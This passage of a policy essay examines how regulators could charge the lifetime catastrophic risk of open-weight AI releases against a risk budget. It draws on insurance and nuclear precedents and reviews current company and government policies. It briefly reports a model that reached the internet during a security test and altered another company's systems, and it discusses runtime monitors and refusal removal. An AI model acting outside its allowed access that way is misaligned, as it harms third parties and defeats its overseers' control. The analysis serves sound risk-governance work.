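| 5 | 0.1% | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 1.28% | 1.18% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 1.76% | 1.53% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 2.39% | 1.99% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 3.20% | 2.58% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 4.26% | 3.36% |

The developer passes its limit in year six and is at more than four times the limit by year ten, all while believing it is using a tenth of it. Over the decade it books 1% in total, while the actual hazards add up to 15%.

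A more careful developer would re-enter every old model each year at its current hazard. It would see a total of 0.90% in year five, realise there was no room for a sixth model, and stop releasing them. But the total would still reach 3.36% in year ten, because the five published models keep getting more dangerous. Even a single model reaches 1.06% in its tenth year. Once the weights are out, a developer can only stop releasing more models or help improve defences. Defences would have to remove about 70% of the hazard to bring it from 3.36% back to 1%.

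This rule rewards publishing early. The first models appear to use little of the budget, and when several developers share one, early releases take up room that later ones will need. If the risk estimate for an old model rises, the increase also leaves less room for new releases, including those from developers who had nothing to do with the old model.

### Charging the whole lifetime at release

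Under the second rule, the developer enters 4.26% on the day it publishes the model and nothing afterwards. The yearly limit can stay the same because, with steady releases, the yearly hazard eventually equals the lifetime risk of one year's releases, as with the dose commitment that ICRPaedia defines. The developer may therefore enter lifetime charges totalling up to 1% each year.

The first model in the ledger would use more than four times that allowance, so the developer can't publish it or any of the nine that follow. The developer could publish one model a year if each model's hazard started at about 0.023% instead of 0.1%. The actual hazard would then rise to just under 1% in the tenth year and stay there, assuming each model stops adding risk after ten years. A safeguard that removed 80% of the original model's hazard for the full ten years would also bring that model within the allowance,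 but nobody has shown that a safeguard can last that long.

The regulator might let the developer save unused allowance. The developer could then publish the original model in year five, another in year nine and a third in year thirteen. The long-run average would stay within 1% a year, but the hazard in year fourteen would be about 1.6%. Saving therefore suits a budget that limits total risk over decades better than one that limits risk in each year.

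This rule gives developers a strong reason to reduce the hazard before release but none afterwards, because paying for better defences later does not reduce the charge already booked. If new scaffolding doubles the estimated risk, the charge also stays the same, and the regulator keeps approving releases that no longer fit within the budget.

### Revaluing the charge every year

The third rule corrects the entry as evidence comes in. Suppose a model's hazard starts at 0.1% a year, and the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that it will stay flat and a 20% chance that it will grow by 30% a year. The lifetime total is 1.0% in the first case and 4.26% in the second, so the expected charge is:

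0.8 × 1.0% + 0.2 × 4.26% = 1.65%

If retests later show that the hazard is growing, the developer has to book another 2.61% against the budget. If they show that it is flat, the developer gets 0.65% back.

Developers now have a reason to care about a model after publishing it. On the rising path, the DNA-screening law in the earlier example would return about 2.6% of the charge if it took effect after three years, which could matter a great deal to a company that wants to publish again. But developers also have a reason not to retest their old models, because without a retest they never have to raise the charges, so somebody else should run the yearly retests.

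The main weakness is that an upward correction comes too late to affect the release that caused it. A developer that had published three such models would have to enter another 7.8%, almost eight years' allowance. This could easily happen, since growth errors tend to affect many models at once. The developer would then have to stop publishing for years while the hazard kept growing. A company that had already left the business would lose nothing.

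### Adding a reserve for error

The fourth rule sets aside part of the budget in advance for such a correction. The developer enters the expected charge plus a reserve large enough to cover a bad but plausible case. Here the reserve is 4.26% − 1.65%, or 2.61%. The table compares the entries for the same model under all four rules.

| Rule | Entry at release | If the hazard grows by 30% a year | If the hazard stays flat |
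|---|---|---|---|
| Each year's risk as it arises | 0.1% | Entries rise to 1.06% by year 10 | 0.1% every year |
| Lifetime, never revised | 1.65% | 2.61% never enters the ledger | 0.65% too much, never returned |
| Lifetime, revalued yearly | 1.65% | Another 2.61% | 0.65% returned |
| Lifetime plus reserve | 4.26% | The reserve covers the increase | 3.26% returned |

The expected charge of 1.65% is an average that already includes the bad case. The reserve is added on top so that the budget still balances if the bad case happens. A developer that calculates its charge from pessimistic growth alone has already included the reserve and shouldn't add another.

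An insurer with thousands of unrelated policies can hold one fairly small reserve for all of them, because they won't all produce claims at once. Growth errors affect models together, so a pooled reserve would have to be nearly as large as the separate reserves combined.

In four out of five cases in the example, this rule reserves budget that the developer never needs. It can also reserve too little. If the hazard grew by 45% a year, the lifetime total would be 8.9%, more than double the entry. The rule still seems the best of the four for open weights, because it is the only one that reserves budget in case the risk turns out higher than expected while the developer can still decide not to publish. This depends on using a yearly revaluation to decide when to draw on the reserve or return it.

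### Booking an API model

An API provider can use something closer to the first rule because it can still withdraw its models. At the start of each year, it books the coming year's hazard for every model it wants to keep running, and if the total exceeds the budget, it has to withdraw at least one. It must also reserve room for the hazard that accrues during a shutdown, so if a shutdown takes six months, it must reserve room for the next six months of hazard.

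The budget also needs an entry for theft, because a developer can't shut down systems that others build with leaked weights, as the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions that someone reportedly leaked the largest Llama 3.1 model before Meta's official release.

Suppose the chance of a theft during the year is 0.5%, and the model follows the rising path. After the first year, 4.16% of hazard remains, so the theft entry is 0.5% × 4.16%, or 0.02%, and the whole first-year charge is 0.12%. The charge for an open-weight release on the same path would be 4.26%. If a theft happens and the weights spread, or if the provider later publishes them, the provider has to enter the remaining hazard in full.

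Suppose the developer in the first ledger launches one API model a year and retires each after five years. From the fifth year on, the running models add 0.90% a year and their theft entries add 0.10%, which just fits the limit. The developer has to delete the retired weights, or their theft entries continue. It also has to retire the models as planned, because a provider that keeps renewing every model for ten years creates the same hazard as a publisher of open weights. A renewal rule at least makes a failure to withdraw visible, because continuing to run a model requires a new entry.

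### What insurers learned from asbestos

Insurers have long had to account for delayed harm. When an insurer sells a year of liability cover, it sets up a reserve for the claims the year's events will eventually cause, including claims nobody has made yet. It re-estimates the reserve as it learns more and takes any shortfall out of later profits. This is the lifetime rule with revaluation, applied to money.

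Asbestos was a severe test of this method because up to 40 years can pass between a worker's exposure and the first malignant cell, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The rating agency AM Best raised its estimate of US property and casualty insurers' eventual asbestos losses from $40 billion in 1997 to $65 billion in 2001 (Insurance Journal, *A.M. Best Foresees Asbestos, Environmental Losses*, 2001). The estimate was $85 billion by 2012 (Claims Journal, *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B*, 2012) and $100 billion in 2016 (Insurance Journal, 2016).

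The estimate therefore grew to 2.5 times its starting value in under twenty years, about the same proportion as the correction from 1.65% to 4.26% in the AI example. In 2001, AM Best thought commercial insurers had underfunded their asbestos and environmental liabilities by almost half.

Part of the reason was that medicine and litigation changed after insurers had sold the policies. Insurance Journal quotes AM Best on improved therapies, earlier diagnosis and "ever evolving litigation strategies", which made the final cost hard to estimate. New ways to fine-tune or scaffold an old model could likewise make its hazard hard to forecast. Estimators were also slow to catch up. Slides from a Casualty Actuarial Society (2015) seminar compared forecasts of mesothelioma claims with actual ones and estimated that insurers would need another $7 billion to $13 billion on top of the $19.4 billion they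 held in asbestos reserves.

Competition makes developers more likely to book too low a charge. The actuarial firm Milliman describes periods when insurers with plenty of capital compete on price and relax their standards. The underpricing can leave them with reserves that are too small, and the losses show up later. Developers racing to publish the best open model would face similar pressure.

AM Best's *Best’s Special Report*, using data to the end of 2024, kept the asbestos estimate at $100 billion and found that insurers had funded 97% of their asbestos and environmental losses. But new asbestos losses rose 37% in 2024, and at the current rate of payment, reserves would last about eight years, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Asbestos losses hit five-year high with a surge to $1.5bn*.

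Insurers could repair their mistake because a solvent insurer can pay an injured worker with money raised later. A risk budget has no equivalent remedy. If a model turns out to be four times as dangerous as the budget recorded, cancelling the next release stops the total from growing further but doesn't protect anyone from the first model.

### Paying in advance to dismantle reactors

Nuclear operators know from the start that their plants will eventually have to be dismantled. In the United States, an operator must arrange a way to pay for this, such as a trust fund or a guarantee from its parent company, before the plant starts running, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general (NRC OIG). A lifetime charge needs the same timing, since the operator makes the arrangement while the regulator can still refuse to let the plant start.

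According to the NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (2026), the regulations set a minimum amount for each type of reactor, which operators then adjust every year for the cost of labour, energy and waste burial. Operators report on their funds every two years and must correct any shortfall by the next report. In the latest review, all 94 operating reactors passed, and their funds held about $84 billion in total at the end of 2024.

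The NRC says that the minimum should provide the bulk of the money but does not represent the actual cost, so a fund that meets it may still fall short. The investment consultancy Callan's *Nuclear Decommissioning Trusts* put the gap at $32 billion in 2024. Plant-by-plant estimates came to over $65 billion, while the formula gave $33 billion. Regulators could make a similar mistake if they gave every open-weight model of a certain size the same standard charge.

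The allowance for future growth also matters. The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* lists an estimated cost of $921 million for Beaver Valley Unit 1 in Pennsylvania and a projected fund of $415 million before dismantling. NRC staff still found no shortfall at any operating reactor, because they also consider factors such as how fast the operator will withdraw money and how much the fund will grow in the meantime. Unused room in a risk budget can't earn interest as a fund can, and the hazard it has to cover may be growing.

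Nuclear funds also show why a developer shouldn't control its own reserve. In 2023 and 2024, regulators found four violations in which operators had spent a total of $266,000 from these funds on unrelated activities, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC could improve decommissioning trust fund oversight, OIG reports* (2025). The sum is small compared with $84 billion, but it took an outside regulator to find it. A developer that held a 2.61% reserve in its own ledger would be tempted to declare it unnecessary just before its next big release.

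If the fund runs short, someone else can pay. NRC notes on the funding reports describe charges to utility customers that will rise to cover any shortfall. But charging customers ten years later can't make up for a shortfall in safety.

### Would this block nearly every open release?

On these numbers, the answer is yes for models that start at 0.1% a year. Entries of 1.65% and 4.26% both exceed the 1% allowance. A developer that thought growth was equally likely to be 0% or 60% a year would have to enter 9.6% before adding any reserve. Someone who doubts the danger could fairly object that the budget amounts to a ban based on ignorance of the risk.

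Most models should start far below 0.1%, however. That figure comes from Greenblatt's estimate for models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. A model with a hundredth of that hazard would need an entry of 0.043% on the same path, and a developer could publish 23 of them a year. But an assessor who fears blame may refuse to write down such a small number. A regulator could therefore exempt models that test below a set level of capability and cover them all with a small shared entry.

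Another option is to cap the charge. Nuclear liability is a precedent, and Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues for a similar arrangement for frontier AI, with limited liability and compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that limiting liability would lower premiums but could create moral hazard, where developers take less care because others bear part of the loss.

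A cap on the risk charge would have a worse effect. If no entry can exceed 1%, society accepts a release with a lifetime risk of 4.26% while leaving 3.26% unrecorded. The developer also gains nothing by reducing the risk to 2%. A regulator that wants to allow the release can raise the limit openly, or record the excess in a public account that counts against everyone's later releases. A cap on growth is easier to defend if retests show that old models' hazards level off.

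Refunds would also make the rule less harsh, but they need evidence. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence, because on the rising path there is a 99.6% chance of getting through the first three years without one, and a model ten times as dangerous would still have a 96% chance. Better grounds would be a retest that found no growth, or a new defence that outsiders had checked. If attackers have just moved to another model, the first developer should get a refund only when someone records the same risk under the new model.

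### Who chooses the growth rate?

A developer that assumes a model's risk will stay at its starting level of 0.1% a year can enter a charge of exactly 1.0% and publish the model within the allowance. The assumed growth rate is the easiest number in the ledger to adjust and the hardest for an outsider to disprove at the time.

An independent body could set a default growth rate for each kind of threat, but a developer should be able to argue for a lower rate if it can produce evidence, such as outside retests of its earlier models. A fixed rate would give careful developers no credit. Trout (2024) makes this criticism in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* of the fees that the US government charged nuclear operators for indemnity. The government multiplied a plant's maximum power by a fixed number, which gave operators no reason to take more care over anything except that power.

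Trout also proposes a way to get honest estimates from the people who know the most, including the developers. The government would survey experts, perhaps every year, on the probability of a given disaster, and use their answers to set a fee for each large training run. It would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. A respondent who expects most others to answer honestly then earns the most, on average, by answering honestly too.

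A developer would still gain from a low fee, so its fee would be calculated without its own answer. Most respondents would be independent experts, and anyone caught colluding would pay a heavy fine. In the same survey, respondents could estimate how the hazard of an open-weight model will have changed one, five and ten years after release, and their estimates would go directly into the ledger. The method can't correct an error that all the experts share, though, and Trout acknowledges that it needs more testing.

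Penalties for a low estimate only work on developers that stay in business. Trout calls AI an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem, in which the party responsible could never pay for the damage. A startup that publishes one dangerous model and closes couldn't pay either, which is another reason to take the reserve at release. It also helps if other developers have to cover the overrun. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that frontier AI companies could insure one another through an industry mutual, and that the rest of the industry could cover the remaining liability when a catastrophe would bankrupt the company responsible. Companies that share an allowance like this would have reason to check each other's growth rates.

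### Budgets that assume someone is in control

Published proposals for AI risk budgets mostly depend on an operator that can still intervene. Campos and colleagues describe risk tolerance as a budget that developers divide among capabilities, for example by allotting more to coding and the cyberattacks it makes possible. They then tie capability levels to controls, such as a security standard that the developer must maintain to keep the yearly risk low enough, but securing the weights no longer limits the risk once the developer has published them.

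*CENTRY* is the most mathematically detailed of them. Its monitor infers a running system's risk from the system's inputs and outputs. When a risk estimate exceeds its budget, the monitor can switch to a safer model, cut the available computing power, disable tools or require human approval. Two of the paper's stated assumptions rule out copies on strangers' computers: the monitor has to observe the system's interactions, and it needs an interface for changing the system's data, hardware or model.

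The guarantees depend on these assumptions. One guarantee, for instance, caps the expected time to contain a problem at the time needed to notice it plus the time needed to reduce the risk. The publisher of open weights can't put a limit on either time.

One result in *CENTRY* covers a system that nobody adjusts. The system stays within budget if its risk ratings start there and would never leave it without intervention. An open-weight model would have to meet this condition, and the rising path violates it. To check whether a model meets it, the developer would need to forecast how the risk develops after release, which is the hard part of a lifetime charge. The budget also limits the risk at each moment, not the total. For an API model, though, this kind of monitoring could supply the figures for each renewal. Nobody has yet tested the framework on a large AI system.

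Other proposals account for open weights more directly. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the yearly harm that a model would add through a public API, then multiply it by a number for the type of release. This number is below 1 for restricted access and can be above 1 for open weights. The result is still harm per year. On the rising path, the first-year hazard would have to be multiplied by about 43 to cover all ten years. Anterola and colleagues describe their values as illustrative and do not intend the calculation to decide releases.

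The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers consider modified versions of a model before release and periodically review whether rising capabilities should change the release threshold. Such a review can make the threshold stricter for the next model. To account for models already published, developers would also have to re-estimate the risk charged for each one and subtract any increase from the remaining budget.

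The idea closest to a charge at release is compulsory insurance. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) proposes it for catastrophes that follow from the spread of a model's weights, whether the developer published them, leaked them by accident or had them stolen. Premiums would rise with the risk and fall when a more thorough evaluation reduced the uncertainty. An insurer could use a lifetime hazard estimate to set the premium, but the premium would not limit the total risk developers add, because a company that could afford the insurance could keep publishing weights.

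## What current policies and laws count

Accounting for a release's lifetime risk requires a forecast of how the risk will change, a period over which to count it, and a limit to compare it with. The table compares six current or recent policies on four questions: whether developers test modified versions of a model, whether they allow for later improvements, over what period they count risk, and what happens if a published model proves too dangerous.

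| Policy | Tests of modified versions | Allowance for later improvements | Period | If a published model proves too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai (2026) | Yes, including fine-tuning by a well-funded attacker | New tests after major changes; periodic review of the limits | None | Hosting sites and others try to limit the harm |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | Yes, for gpt-oss | New assessment before weights become public, but no forecast | None | No remedy for copies |
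| Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) | With tools that an attacker could add | Covers only tools that already exist | None | No remedy for copies |
| Mistral's published policy (as of July 2025) | No | No | None | No remedy for copies |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, with methods that attackers could realistically use | A safety margin of no fixed size | None | The European Commission can demand withdrawal or recall |
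| US voluntary review (2026) | Apparently leaves out open-weight models | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

None of the six policies and laws counts lifetime risk at release. The EU's safety margin comes closest, because it covers improvements people make after the assessment.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* as a companion to a broader policy. Many of that policy's rules assume that a developer can restrict access, monitor use or undo a release, so they looked for replacements that would still work once the weights were public.

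The broader policy has red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning. A model behind an API can be more capable before it crosses a line, because the provider's filters and account bans reduce the risk. Developers should treat an open-weight model as crossing the same line at a lower level of capability.

The framework doesn't specify how much lower, leaving that to an overall judgment that also depends on how well society could withstand an attack. A country that screens DNA orders could therefore accept a more capable model than one that doesn't. But published weights will reach both countries, so it would be safer to base the limit on the weaker country's defences.

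Developers then place each model in one of three zones. In the green zone, they can publish the weights, provided the risk is broadly acceptable both for the model and for versions others might make of it, including ones with refusals removed. In the yellow zone, they can release the model in a more limited way, such as to vetted researchers or through an API, as Z.ai did at first with GLM-5.3. In the red zone, they suspend the release and reassess the model.

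These zones work well for decisions about today's risk, but a model can change zones after publication. If the red zone began at a hazard of 0.5% a year, a model on the rising path would enter it in its eighth year. A developer that classified the model correctly on release day would have followed the framework and still published a model that ended up in the red zone.

The framework allows for such a reclassification but leaves the response to the wider ecosystem. Sites that distribute models can run checks, and researchers can use hidden marks in the weights to trace altered copies back to the original, although a determined person can remove the marks. Developers can also watch for misuse of similar API models, which may show what people are doing with the open ones. These measures might mean fewer people find or use the model, but someone who already has a copy can ignore them.

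Developers are also supposed to retest a model after a significant change in its training data, later training, architecture, use of tools or form of release. They make most of these changes themselves. It is unclear whether anyone would have to retest a three-year-old model if an outsider wrote much better scaffolding for it.

The framework recommends a periodic review of release limits. It also states that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open weights than for API models, and that developers should reflect this when they report and use the estimates. A developer that quantified this uncertainty would then need only a number of years and a total limit to calculate a lifetime charge.

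### What developers promise

Company policies also lack a total limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. All twelve scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. Many of their limits use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

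A company that promises to keep its risk "acceptable" has set no numerical limit from which to subtract a charge of 4.26%. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. This approach sets no limit on total risk if it allows each company to be as risky as the last one.

The scores are based on what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The criteria also follow the framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom helped write the assessment, so a company with a different but sensible approach could score badly. Still, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

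Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, publishing an existing model's weights can require a new assessment. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, for further safety work, and its malicious fine-tuning test of the model was stricter than any test most developers have reported. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, said the delay might set an important precedent, but also that OpenAI was following its own rules with no outside oversight. OpenAI's process did not add anything to its estimate of the risk to account for methods developed after release.

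Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, published in February 2025, sets limits based on how much a model would help someone carry out specific catastrophic scenarios involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Meta's testers account for the tools and scaffolding an attacker could add, but only those in the current ecosystem, so they don't count later improvements. Meta also considers a model's benefits when it decides on a release, but it doesn't account for risks and benefits separately.

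When Meta published the Llama 4 weights in 2025, it released no assessment of the models against its own framework, according to Özcan and colleagues. In a later policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta acknowledges that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped, as Concordia AI and Z.ai note.

Mistral had published even less. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found only a policy for filtering users' inputs and no tests of dangerous capabilities. By then, the company had reportedly committed to the EU's Code of Practice, which would require much more of it for its most capable models.

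### The EU's power to demand a recall

The EU AI Act applies to open and closed models, and puts extra duties on developers of models that could pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, whose final version appeared in July 2025. Its measures for open-weight models with systemic risk include evaluations, adversarial testing, reports of serious incidents and protection against cyberattacks. Because developers can't easily monitor published weights, the Code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

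Signatories also have to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capability improvements after the assessment, capabilities that testers missed, and safeguards that people get around. These are largely the same uncertainties that raise a lifetime charge. But the Code does not specify the margin's size or how many years it must cover. A margin that allowed the hazard to double would be exceeded in the fourth year of the rising path, when the hazard reaches 0.22% a year.

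If a model turns out to be too dangerous, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is strong for API models, because the provider can cut off access for everyone in the EU.

A provider of open weights could delete its download page, ask hosting sites to remove other copies, and shut down any service it runs with the model. Law-abiding companies in Europe would probably stop using the model. People who wanted it for an attack could keep their copies, and sites outside the EU could still offer the file.

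The formula used earlier for withdrawing an API model can roughly estimate the effect of such a recall. Suppose a recall midway through the fourth year removed a fifth of the later hazard (an invented figure), mainly by making the model harder for casual users to find. The charge would fall from 4.2% to about 3.5%. If the provider had offered the model only through an API, the same order could have reduced the charge to 0.5%.

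The law also applies to anyone who significantly changes a published model's capabilities or systemic risk. They become the provider of the new version and take on a provider's duties. This gives companies a reason to be careful when they fine-tune, but an anonymous person who removes a model's refusals is unlikely to register with EU regulators.

The threat of a fine may be most useful before publication, when a developer can still change its mind. Özcan and colleagues worried that European regulators might examine open models much less rigorously than equally capable closed ones. From an accounting point of view, open models need closer scrutiny because regulators have so little power over them after release.

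### From monitoring to export controls in the United States

In 2024, a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. President Biden had requested the report in an executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary cooperation between the US government and AI companies on the release of frontier models. Open-weight models apparently don't have to go through the resulting safety review, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He attributes the exclusion partly to Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies, which campaigned against restrictions on Chinese open models.

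MacCarthy gives Meta as an example of why exempting open-weight models from review makes little sense. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would mean giving up control of it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. Violations of a vague framework would be hard to prove, so the law could make developers reluctant to promise something as specific as a risk budget.

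The government has acted much more forcefully through export controls. The letter that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 also covered a related model, Mythos 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated access to a hosted model as an export, so the legal basis is uncertain.

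Chris McGuire, a former official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had also controlled exports of AI models, but that the Trump administration was not enforcing those rules.

The June letter worked quickly because Anthropic still controlled the models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that Chinese models can be downloaded and cannot be switched off from the United States, which some customers see as an advantage. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk from open weights if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

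Computing power is one possible point of control. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted the use of advanced chips in data centres that serve companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting the hardware in a third country.

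This rule could slow the training of future open models, but it will do little about the misuse of weights already published. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of the bureau's measure of processing performance. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. The compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit in the memory of 18 H100s. A group wanting to run the model for an attack could therefore rent the chips it needed and stay far below the threshold, even if it were based in one of the countries covered.

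China may have more influence over what gets published, because its companies produce many of the strongest open-weight models. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed adding AI models to a list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that registration covers activities including selling and licensing technology abroad, but that it is less clear what counts as exporting a model.

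Moonshot published the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights less than three weeks later, so the interim rule has not stopped all open releases. A licence for publishing weights would at least apply at the right time, before anyone could download them. However, China has mostly used the list to gain leverage over other countries, and there is no sign that officials would base a licence on a model's catastrophic risk over ten years.

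### The case for monitoring without restriction

NTIA based its case for monitoring largely on marginal risk, meaning the risk open models add compared with closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and weights that were already public. Without that comparison, the government might restrict an open model more severely than an alternative with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Open models also let people adapt AI to other languages and use it without sending private data to the developer. NTIA thought the existing evidence was too limited to settle whether future models should be restricted, and many of the organisations that commented favoured the same approach. GitHub, for example, said the available evidence did not justify government restrictions.

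NTIA did not mean that releasing an unsafe model was fine as long as other models were equally unsafe. It also recognised a serious problem with waiting for evidence, since proof of a danger might arrive only after the dangerous model was public. Any restriction would then work best on models not yet released.

Monitoring is a reasonable policy if open models become dangerous gradually and the early ones do little harm, because the government can learn from each release and act before the next. This works poorly if a single model could enable a pandemic. Monitoring also has to include tests, because records of misuse would come too late and an early period without misuse would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

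MacCarthy instead proposes reviewing open models before release and banning those that fail. The usual objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding users, since anyone else could find the weights abroad. He replies that a banned model would still circulate illegally but would be harder to get, because most people need a site like Hugging Face to download a large model or a cloud company to run it, and American law can reach both.

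The estimates for bioterrorism give this reply some support. In Righetti's risk model, much of the added hazard comes from the large number of people with moderate skills, some of whom would give up if the AI model were hard to find. A ban would do much less against a capable and determined group. It would also be weaker against a small AI model that runs on a laptop, since users can easily share the file and don't need a cloud company to run it. MacCarthy accepts that the US would need other countries to cooperate, particularly China.

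### The case for tiered release

Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they can show that it is safe. Most models could remain fully open. If a model is above a set danger level but would still be useful to science, approved researchers could download the weights, much as they can apply for medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

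Their main reason is that a developer can always widen a limited release but can't reverse a full one. They also think waiting for clear evidence of harm is dangerous when capabilities are advancing so fast. And they want common standards, because one company's caution achieves little if another publishes a similar model. In May 2025, Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because of possible weapons risks. That July, an update to DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on combined general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risks, so this doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous, but nobody was required to check before DeepSeek published it.

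Tiered release also has drawbacks. Somebody has to pay for the vetting, security and computers, and small companies or researchers in poorer countries may find it hard to get approval. Özcan and colleagues concede that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access.

The tiers also differ more in risk than they might seem to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 approved researchers download a model on the rising path, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of leaking it. The chance that the weights become public is 18% in the first year and 86% over ten years. If the researchers do no harm and a leaked copy adds risk from the year after the leak, the programme has a ten-year charge of about 2.9%, compared with 4.26% for publishing the weights. With 20 researchers, the charge would be about 0.5%. A sandbox avoids these extra copies,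 and the developer can still close it if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.
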